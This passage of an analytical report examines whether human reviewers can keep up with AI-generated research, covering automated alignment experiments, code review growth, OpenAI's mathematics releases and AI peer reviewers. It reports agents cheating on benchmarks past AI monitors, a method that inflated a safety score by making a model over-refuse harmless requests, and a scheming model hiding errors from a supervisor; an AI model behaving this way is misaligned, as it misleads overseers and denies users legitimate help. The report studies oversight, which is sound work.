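The agents proposed 1,601 methods across the main runs. People did not review each one, and Chen and colleagues write that there were far more than a person could inspect by rerunning them. AI monitors approved the methods in advance, and other monitors read the records afterwards to look for cheating. They flagged 39 runs (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded. None of the reported methods came from these runs. The true rate of cheating could be higher because the monitors may have missed some, even though these agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

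The 30 human ideas received more human attention. A second expert checked whether each one was technically sound and followed the rules, and could ask for changes or reject it.

Most of the human checking described in the study happened before the agents started. For each candidate benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to make sure the benchmark measured what it should. The study doesn't report how long this took or how long people spent examining the winning methods, so a forecaster can't calculate the review time per finding.

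With four to six benchmarks for each failure, people would have read roughly 2,000 to 3,000 examples and responses to check the benchmarks. At a minute each, that would take about 33 to 50 hours. Spending half an hour on each of the agents' 1,601 short papers would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. The time needed to check the benchmarks also does not depend on how many methods the agents then propose.

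This works only if people foresee how a method could raise the score without improving the model. In a longer experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48, more than twice the eventual winner's score, but it made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The researchers had expected this and added a check that rejected the method. Without that check, the agents' best result would have been a model that looked safer but was less helpful.

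### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research questions whose answers no program could grade. They gave the agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to the 2026 NeurIPS conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The original authors then judged the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

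The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The original authors "unambiguously rejected" both papers, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's post about the study. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and neither result shows how agents would do on an alignment question. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach. But the study shows that agents can build and run experiments for six days and still fail to answer the question the experiments were meant to settle.

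The reviewers had spent months or years in the field and had already worked on the exact question, so they could compare the agents' findings with their own. Kirgis and colleagues chose them because ordinary peer review is overstretched and its verdicts vary too much. A company couldn't check large amounts of new research this way, because people would first have to do every project themselves. But it could use the method on a small sample to test whether its cheaper reviewers, human or AI, reach the same verdicts as people who already know the answer.

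Both papers needed expert attention even though they failed, and the team also analyzed the results itself to understand them. A bad paper can take experts as long to review as a good one, and longer if they want to find out what went wrong.

### Choosing the next step in a project

Anthropic has tested part of the judgement that open-ended research requires. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on problems such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice.

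Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On these, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

These figures can't say who would choose better over a whole project without knowing how often researchers make weak choices. For a rough calculation, suppose a model wins 64% of the time at weak moments and 20% at strong ones:

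| Share of moments when the researcher chooses badly | How often the model's choice would win |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 68% | 50% |
| 100% | 64% |

The model would win most of the time only if the researcher chose badly at more than two-thirds of such moments. Real projects also contain many moments that belong in neither set, so the table shows only how strongly the result depends on the selection.

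The selection matters less for comparing models. Both models were tested on the same 129 moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence of progress, but it is weak because with so few moments each percentage could be off by about eight points either way. The judge was also a Claude model and may have preferred reasoning like its own, though its rulings in the second set didn't always favour the models.

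A model that does well at weak moments could still be useful as an adviser. Researchers could ask for its proposal at every step and take it only when it seemed better than their own. But they would have to recognise a weak moment as it happened, whereas the judge already knew how the session had ended. Reading all the proposals would also use some of the time the model was supposed to save.

### What a score does to the number of reviews

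For nine of the ten failures in the August study, five agents proposed at least 150 methods within 48 hours. A person who spent half an hour reading the short paper on each method, eight hours a day, would finish 32 in two days. If a person had needed to read every paper, the project would have passed the volume limit on its first day. The researchers avoided a backlog because they didn't need to read about the methods that scored badly.

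A forecaster who counts every method as an item for review will therefore expect a backlog far too soon. For problems with a reliable score, only the benchmarks and winning methods need checking. If each problem takes five hours of work on the benchmarks and five on the winning method, a company whose agents tackle ten problems a week needs 100 hours of review a week, however many methods they try. The load grows when the company takes on more problems, which is why Anthropic expects evaluation, rather than producing ideas, to become the main constraint on alignment research.

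Running more attempts still makes the winning method harder to trust. Suppose one method in a thousand gets a high score through a trick that the monitors miss. The chance of at least one such method is 14% among 150 methods and 78% among 1,500, and that method may well have the highest score. A company that runs ten times as many agents on the same problem should therefore examine the winner more thoroughly. In the August study, the methods also became more complicated as each run went on, which would make that examination take longer.

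Agents may produce fewer studies of the most worrying failures. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that others have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet. An experiment that takes two days instead of half an hour can be run only about a hundredth as often on the same chips. Reviewers might then have enough time for each study but no reliable score to help them judge it.

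None of this shows where the difficulty limit is. Both Anthropic studies used problems where a score could determine which method was better, so they measured what agents can do when expert judgement matters least. A higher score next year would show that the agents had improved, but not whether people could still recognise a mistake in work that has no score. The rejected papers don't show where the limit is either, because their faults were obvious to reviewers who had already studied the question.

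Anthropic hopes that progress on weak-to-strong supervision will eventually help people train agents to evaluate fuzzy tasks. But researchers can measure how much of the performance gap a method recovers only where they have correct labels, so they would still have to extrapolate to tasks that nobody can grade. Wen and colleagues expect that agents trained only to achieve good results will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify. They can still understand the agents' ideas, although a few seemed like ideas people would not have had.

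Researchers could use the same experiments to learn more about reviewers with little extra work. They could show experts an agent's method and its main score, hide the results of later tests, and ask whether the method would work on new data or a larger model. In April, for example, the experts would have had to predict which of two successful methods would fail on coding. Researchers could then compare the predictions with the hidden results to measure how often the experts were right, though only for research whose results somebody can eventually check.

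## Review backlogs already seen in code and papers

In Anthropic's experiments, researchers could ignore most of what the agents produced because a program had scored it. Software teams, conference organisers and mathematicians rarely have such a reliable score, and all three now have far more work to check than a few years ago. The best records come from a software company, where unread work didn't pile up for long because people started checking less of it.

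### Code at Anthropic

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Research staff polled in March estimated their own gain at about four times, and Anthropic thinks even this is somewhat too high.

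For review load, however, lines of code may be the better measure, because a reviewer has to read every line whether or not it was worth writing. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024, then rose eightfold in about 18 months, doubling roughly every six months. Hiring more engineers doesn't solve the problem, because the figure is already per engineer. If each engineer spends as much time reviewing as before, each hour of review now has to cover eight times as much code. A team that could have reviewed eight times its output at the end of 2024 would have had no spare capacity left by the spring of 2026.

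Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they merge, but it doesn't say how long the queue for human review has become or how many hours people spend on it. Other human work has fallen behind too. Staff have far more ideas for projects and tools than they can pursue. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a security effort, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, and patching them became the bottleneck.

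The surge in code extends well beyond one company. GitHub, where most of the world's software is built, recorded about a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 GitHub was recording 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 average. Nobody has suggested that the number of people able to review code has grown nearly as fast.

### A company that doubled its output per developer

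*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses much fuller records of code review, from a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can discuss and approve before it merges. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

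Developers who adopted AI early were already more productive than the rest, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated AI's effect. He et al. instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same, which removes anything that affected everyone equally, such as holidays.

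Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI probably caused only part of this. The main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise with use. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

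Total volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while output per developer rose to 2.09 times. This implies about 1.5 times as many active developers, and the number of reviewers grew by the same factor. The load on each reviewer doubled because each developer was producing twice as much.

The company mostly let more changes through with little or no human attention, rather than hiring more reviewers or letting changes wait. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

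These percentages understate the change because the total was growing. Combining them with the growth in volume shows what happened for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes with a written comment rose by two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but reviewers are unlikely to have had time to read twice as many changes just as carefully. The number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold.

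The totals provide measured growth rates for the backlog formula. The company's code volume doubled about every eight months. Because it also added reviewers, the load on each one doubled about every 13 months. At that rate, a team able to review eight times its current load would reach its limit in just over three years. At Anthropic's rate of growth in lines per engineer, it would do so in 18 months. Both figures are for code, and the company is not typical. It did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new codebases, where developers gained more from AI than in older ones.

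### How the backlog disappeared from the figures

He et al. measured how long it took to finish 90% of pull requests, counting from the first commit. This time rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For changes that received a written comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall time fell because more changes received no written comment, so the drop doesn't show that reviewers had caught up.

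AI-written changes also took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. They received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The 20% figure measures elapsed time rather than working time, so it can't be used directly as review time per item. It suggests, though, that forecasters should not assume AI work takes the same time to review as human work. The changes were also getting bigger, as lines changed per developer rose 2.4-fold, more than the number of pull requests.

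Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of the total. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or automated reviewers may have replaced it adequately. The damage may also take longer to appear. Reverts reflect only faults that someone noticed and chose to undo, and they are weak evidence of whether people will understand the code in two years. He and colleagues interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, not as proof that there was no harm.

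### Conference papers and the number of authors

It is harder to tell how much AI has contributed to the growth in conference papers. NeurIPS received about 2.3 times as many submissions in 2025 as in 2020, but more authors would have meant more papers even without AI. The estimates mentioned earlier were that language models raise researchers' output by 24 to 89%. If every NeurIPS author had used them and gained that much, AI would account for roughly a factor of 1.24 to 1.89, and growth in the number of authors for the remaining factor of 1.8 to 1.2. Since not everyone uses the tools or gains that much, AI's real contribution was probably smaller.

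New authors can also become reviewers, as new developers did at the software company, but an author who uses AI to write twice as many papers adds work without adding a reviewer. A conference that grows by a fifth may therefore be able to keep its standards if the growth comes from new authors. If it comes from AI, the same people will have to review more papers.

Reviewing load at ACL Rolling Review rose quickly between the January and May 2026 cycles. Submissions per reviewer went from 1.2 to 1.6, and submissions per qualified area chair went from 7.4 to 12. Some of this increase may depend on which conferences use each cycle, and two cycles are too few to establish a trend.

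Reviewers have also lost a quick way to sort papers. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that they used to treat clear, thorough prose as a sign of clear thinking and careful method. This did little harm when good writing took a lot of effort, but a single author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. This would make them harder to fool, but they would need either more time for each paper or another quick way to decide which papers deserve attention.

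Conferences have started to look to AI for help with reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot that added AI reviews to human ones for the 2026 AAAI conference.

No alignment venue or forum appears to publish comparable figures for submissions, reviewers and hours spent. Any estimate of whether alignment reviewers are falling behind must therefore rely on data from larger fields, where most papers are not about alignment. The planned alignment journal could partly fix this with little effort by publishing these figures from its first issue, though they would not cover research that companies do not publish.

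### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had produced them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science.

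The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, 372 results would take about 1,100 hours, which fifty copies of the model could finish in a day. A few results did not follow the standard procedure, including one whose write-up people edited for readability, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

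About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each group has one main result, a computer had checked about 156 of the 372 results. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that unformalised results might contain errors.

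OpenAI had set a higher standard in August, when it published ten results from its Astra model, all with Lean proofs (The Next Web, *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*). In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI wrote that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and it took responsibility for their correctness. By October the number of results had grown 37-fold, but the number with machine-checked proofs had grown only about 16-fold. OpenAI chose to publish without waiting for formal proofs of the rest.

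Mathematicians found mistakes almost immediately. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

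These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the actual error rate is unknown because nobody has reported how many manuscripts experts have read closely. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

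OpenAI planned to add more formal proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. At the end of November, Infobae still reported that about 42% of the main results had them.

Manually checking the 216 main results without a Lean proof would take much longer than producing them did. If an expert needed 40 hours for each, which would be quick for a major theorem, checking them all would take 8,640 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. The model took about 650 hours to produce them. Sharing the work among many people would help only if they knew the right fields.

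Some manuscripts were also badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read one about a favourite problem of his. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, though another mathematician thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

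Kostakos expects AI prose to be uniformly good and therefore no longer useful to reviewers for sorting papers. In this case the prose was often bad, and a referee who judged by it could have rejected a correct proof. For now, reviewers can't safely judge a paper by whether it is written well or badly.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would help reviewers decide how sceptical to be. If the model usually reported when it had failed, an unchecked proof would deserve some initial trust. If it produced a confident proof for almost every problem and OpenAI's staff picked the ones that looked best, the errors left in those proofs would be the most convincing ones.

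### What a proof checker leaves to people

When a proof passes Lean, people don't need to check its steps, but they still need to check whether the statement is new, whether it is worth proving, and whether it matches the claim in the paper.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows that this last check can fail. The problem, which carries a $1 million prize, is whether equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop a solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. OpenAI published the result on 8 September.

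Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but in a different way from the paper. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. The mistake is therefore unlikely to invalidate the result, but until the team showed this, anyone who studied the paper could reasonably have believed that a computer had checked its argument. This was among the most closely watched proofs of the year, so a mismatch in one of the roughly 156 formalised results from October might go unnoticed for much longer.

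On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, on which much of modern physics rests, is mathematically sound. The proof is 1,147 pages long. OpenAI hasn't released it, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that it is correct before its release. An expert who checked ten pages every working day would need more than five months to finish.

Proof checkers can't settle some questions about research. All ten of the August results had formal proofs, and experts still accused OpenAI of research misconduct, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. After the October release, several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't answer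 Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, reviewers now have to judge whether an AI system asked a worthwhile question as well as whether it answered correctly.

### How far these cases carry over to alignment research

Alignment researchers write a lot of code, so they can expect a similar increase in review load for experiment code. The software company's stable revert rate should reassure them less. When a product breaks, customers complain and an engineer undoes the change, but an experiment with a bug often still produces a plausible number. Suppose an agent writes code to test how often a model lies, and a filter accidentally discards the longest conversations, where most of the lies occur. The program runs without errors and the model looks honest, so nobody has a reason to revert the code.

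The closest equivalent to Lean is a benchmark that a program can score, such as those in Anthropic's August experiment. A benchmark offers a weaker guarantee, because Lean checks that a theorem follows from its assumptions, while a model that passes an honesty benchmark may have learned only to recognise the benchmark. There is no such program for checking conceptual research or overall safety assessments.

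Conference reviewing is closer to this harder work, since referees have to judge whether a question matters and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. But organizers rarely find out which decisions were right. They can count late reviews and overloaded area chairs, but not how many bad papers got through because a referee was rushed. Their figures are therefore useful for forecasting the volume limit but of little use for forecasting the difficulty limit.

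The mathematics release doesn't clearly show the difficulty limit either. Experts who couldn't follow a manuscript had often looked at it only briefly, and some blamed the writing, so a clearer version or a few months of work might be enough for them to understand it. The evidence would be clearer if specialists still couldn't agree on whether a proof was right after studying it for as long as they wanted.

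Mathematicians can take that time because little depends on the answer, whereas an AI company may want to release its next model within weeks. Mathematics also has many more potential reviewers than alignment research. If a company published 372 alignment results in one day and each took 40 hours to check, review would take 14,880 hours. At the 2,400 hours a week calculated earlier for the whole alignment field, reviewers would need about six weeks, even if they reviewed nothing else and any of them could review any result.

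AI companies could watch for the same decline in their own alignment research. For each study, they could record whether a person examined it closely enough to write comments, how long the review took, and how long the study waited for it. They would need to report the closely reviewed studies separately, since an average over all studies would look better as more skipped review. The software company instead defined success as the number of merged pull requests, which kept rising while close review declined.

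## Tests of AI reviewers as extra capacity

An AI reviewer can work as fast as the agents whose output it checks. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes a single system that reviewed 22,977 papers for the 2026 conference of AAAI, one of the main AI research associations, in less than a day and for under a dollar each. A company that can afford to run more research agents can also afford more AI reviewers. But people still have to deal with what the reviewers report and what they miss, so AI review delays the point when output exceeds human review capacity only if it saves people time without letting more errors through.

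### How AI reviews compare with human ones

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes an unusually strong case for AI reviewers. The study used 124 draft papers that academics had sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review papers before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews, which authors and former journal editors rated very highly. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper twice, once with only the manuscript and the experts' instructions, and once with a custom prompt and web search.

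Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, preferred the AI review to the human one every time. Three former journal editors, who compared ten randomly chosen pairs, preferred the AI review 87% of the time. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods, theory and the discussion of weaknesses. King and Worthington found no fabricated sources in the AI reviews, and incorrect claims were about a third as common there as in the human reviews.

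Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges didn't have the original papers, so they may have preferred the AI reviews for their form rather than their substance. King and Worthington tried to rule this out by rewriting human reviews in the AI's style, to see whether GPT-5.5 simply preferred AI prose, and by checking each review's claims against the manuscript. Neither test would reveal a serious flaw that both the human and AI reviews had missed. Musgrave also points out that a good human reviewer focuses on the few problems that matter most, whereas the judges' list of topics rewarded reviews that covered everything.

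King and Worthington cite two other recent comparisons, which had mixed results. In one, covering 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, covering 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

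The AAAI pilot was much larger but relied on opinions. Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires about human and AI reviews. They rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest lead was for identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. They also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

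Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The AI reviews were added to the human ones, and respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long. The pilot therefore showed that AI can produce reviews at this scale, but it did not show that a conference could manage with fewer reviewers.

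### Agreement with reviewers and finding errors

Researchers often test an AI reviewer by comparing its accept-or-reject decisions with those of a conference. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) did this for the reviewer in The AI Scientist, a system that also proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers.

Researchers submitted three papers generated by an AI system to a conference workshop, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper scored highly enough to be accepted, though the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the researchers had picked the three papers from a larger set. They judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

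The system's automated reviewer writes five reviews of a paper and combines them into a decision. It had a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. On papers published after the model's training data ended, it fell to 66%, the same as for people. But the mistakes were very different:

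| Reviewer | Accepts papers that were rejected | Rejects papers that were accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (an experiment at NeurIPS 2021) | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017 to 2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

The automated reviewer is far more lenient than people. Used as a filter, it would pass about half of the papers that a conference rejected, so it would save human reviewers little work.

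A higher score for matching conference decisions wouldn't show that an AI reviewer was better at finding errors. Conferences reject correct papers for being dull and accept papers with unnoticed mistakes. An AI reviewer would lose marks for rejecting an accepted paper in which it had found a fatal mistake, and it could get a perfect score by repeating every human oversight. Conference decisions also vary between reviewers. In the NeurIPS experiment, reviewers rejected about half of the papers that other reviewers had accepted.

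*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) has the same limitation. It compares a model's scores for finance papers with whether three leading journals later published them. A model that predicts publication accurately could help editors decide what to read first, but accurate predictions wouldn't show that the papers it favoured were correct.

Planting known errors in papers is a more direct test. The AAAI team had a model insert 783 faults into papers from the previous year's conference, then checked whether the reviewing system found them. It found 64%, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt. It did best on faults in correctness (76%) and worst on faults in how a paper describes its significance (45%). It had identified 53% of the significance faults at an intermediate stage, but left some of them out of its final review.

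In a medical test, researchers led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 AI models three papers with planted errors from a 2008 study, according to Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*. The 607 human reviewers in the 2008 study had found 27% of the errors. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the weakest found more than half. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers, because nobody had asked them to list every error and many may have stopped at the first one that justified rejection.

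Catching most errors is of limited use if the reviewer also raises many false alarms, because someone has to check each criticism. A team at CMU, Carnegie Mellon University, compared its own reviewing tool with two others on 78 papers:

| Tool | Criticisms per paper | Share that were sound | Unsound criticisms per paper | Time to check them all at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer | 4.7 | 95.5% | 0.2 | 47 minutes |
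| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 11.1 | 59.8% | 4.5 | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| OpenAIReview | 18.6 | 57.6% | 7.9 | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The last two columns are rough calculations, and the ten-minute figure is an assumption. The longer lists also contain more sound criticisms, about 11 per paper for OpenAIReview and 4.5 for CMU's tool. A team short of reviewers might prefer the short list, but a team checking a result that a deployment depends on should probably take the time to go through the long one.

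### What Anthropic's code reviewer catches

Anthropic's automated code reviewer, which the company has also released to customers, uses several agents to look for bugs and security flaws. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs*. It flagged problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a case in which the reviewer caught a change that would have broken a service's login system. The engineer who wrote the change said they wouldn't have caught the problem on their own.

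Anthropic also ran the reviewer on past changes to its codebase and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The test is useful because the bugs were real and had got past the company's other checks. However, Anthropic attributes that code to its engineers, so the result is better evidence of how well Claude finds people's mistakes than of how well it finds its own.

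Catching a third of the bugs doesn't make up for the growth in code. The Decoder reports that output per developer at Anthropic tripled in a year. If bugs increase in proportion to code, tripling the code and catching a third of the bugs would still double the number of incidents.

### Filtering out invalid results before people read them

AI reviewers may save more human time if they only discard work and leave every acceptance to people. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed a filter of this kind for research in which valid results are rare. They cap the share of valid results the filter may lose, for example at 5%, and then try to discard as many invalid ones as possible. Overall accuracy would be a bad target because, if only 20 of 1,000 candidate results were valid, a filter that rejected all of them would be 98% accurate but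 lose every valid result.

Their method rests on the idea that it is easier to check whether a particular step is wrong than to search a whole solution for mistakes. It works in four steps:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and then splits each part again, stopping early if a part is already simple enough.
2. At every level, from the whole solution down to the smallest part, it proposes possible errors and explains why each might be fatal.
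3. A second component, the validator, examines each proposed error several times with the full solution in view. It decides whether the error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
4. The filter takes the proposed error that the validator most often judged serious. If the share of "serious" verdicts reaches a set threshold, it discards the solution. Otherwise the solution goes to a person.

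A lower threshold discards more bad solutions but also more good ones, so the cap determines how low it can go. Nie and colleagues compared the method with voting, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times. They tested both on mathematical problems with known answers, which they hid from the models. With an open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, and a 5% cap, the filters discarded these shares of the invalid solutions:

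| Problems | Voting | Proposing and validating errors | The same with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam (university competition) | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof (research) | 36% | 58% | 62% |

These rates can be applied to 1,000 candidates of which 20 are valid. At the 5% cap, each filter loses one valid result and keeps 19. On research problems, voting discards 35.9% of the 980 invalid candidates and leaves 628, so people have to read 647 in all. Proposing and validating errors leaves 412 invalid candidates:

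| Filter | Invalid candidates left | Total for people to read | Candidates read per valid result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Voting, research problems | 628 | 647 | 34 |
| Proposing and validating errors, research problems | 412 | 431 | 23 |
| With a trained validator, research problems | 369 | 388 | 20 |
| With a trained validator, Putnam problems | 102 | 121 | 6 |

On research problems, the untrained method cuts human reading by more than half. If output doubles every four months, this delays a backlog by about five months, and a filter that performed as well as the trained one did on Putnam problems would delay it by a year. The real gain could be smaller, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they reported results on, whereas a company would have to set its threshold in advance from past cases.

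The delay also happens only once. When the agents produce 2,000 candidates, the same filter sends 862 to people. To keep the number at 431 while output doubles three times, the filter would have to discard 80%, then 91%, then 96% of invalid candidates, up from 58%. If output doubles every four months, the filter would have to improve that much within a year. Even with a perfect filter, the review load would eventually grow, because the number of valid results grows too.

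Humans still need to check what the filter passes, because about 96% of the results that passed the untrained filter on research problems were wrong. Leike considers it tolerable to reject good proposals in alignment research, so a company short of reviewers might let the filter reject more than 5% of valid results. But it couldn't do this with warnings that a model is dangerous, which may be the one kind of result it must not miss.

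### Supervising a model that is stronger than the supervisor

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. They all depend on turning one hard judgement into easier ones. One model might criticise another's work, two models might argue opposite sides before a human judge, or people might break a task into pieces small enough to check.

Nie and colleagues' experiments give some evidence of how far this can go. They deliberately used weak models as reviewers to imitate reviewing problems that are too hard for the reviewer to solve reliably, and many of the wrong solutions came from stronger models. When gpt-oss-120b judged each research-level solution once, it couldn't discard any invalid ones without breaking the 5% cap. With the error-proposing method, it discarded 58% of them.

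More computing power helped only up to a point. With plain voting, the share of invalid solutions discarded levelled off as the number of votes rose towards 64. Splitting solutions into smaller parts gave most of its benefit within two rounds. The weak reviewer had reached something like a limit on how difficult a solution it could check. Changing the method moved that limit, but even the trained version let through 38% of invalid research-level solutions.

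The supervisors in these tests were models, and the errors were unintentional ones in mathematics, where each mistake is at a particular place in the argument. An overall safety assessment may be wrong because it omits something, and a filter that searches each passage for errors might never suggest the missing experiment. A scheming model could also hide its errors where it expected the supervisor not to look.

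*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that assists human reviewers. The system lists a paper's claims, compares them with the literature and the derivations, and runs the paper's code where it can. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers found 9.4 problems per paper with the system's reports and 5.6 without them, and spent 74% less time when they had the reports. If this held for alignment research, the same people could review almost four times as many papers. If research output doubled every four months, that would postpone a backlog by nearly eight months.

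But the reviewers could already judge these papers to some extent without help, so the study is evidence about whether AI help saves time, not whether it lets reviewers judge work beyond their ability. To test that, researchers would have to give reviewers AI help with papers in a field they don't know and have specialists grade their verdicts.

### When the reviewer and the author share blind spots

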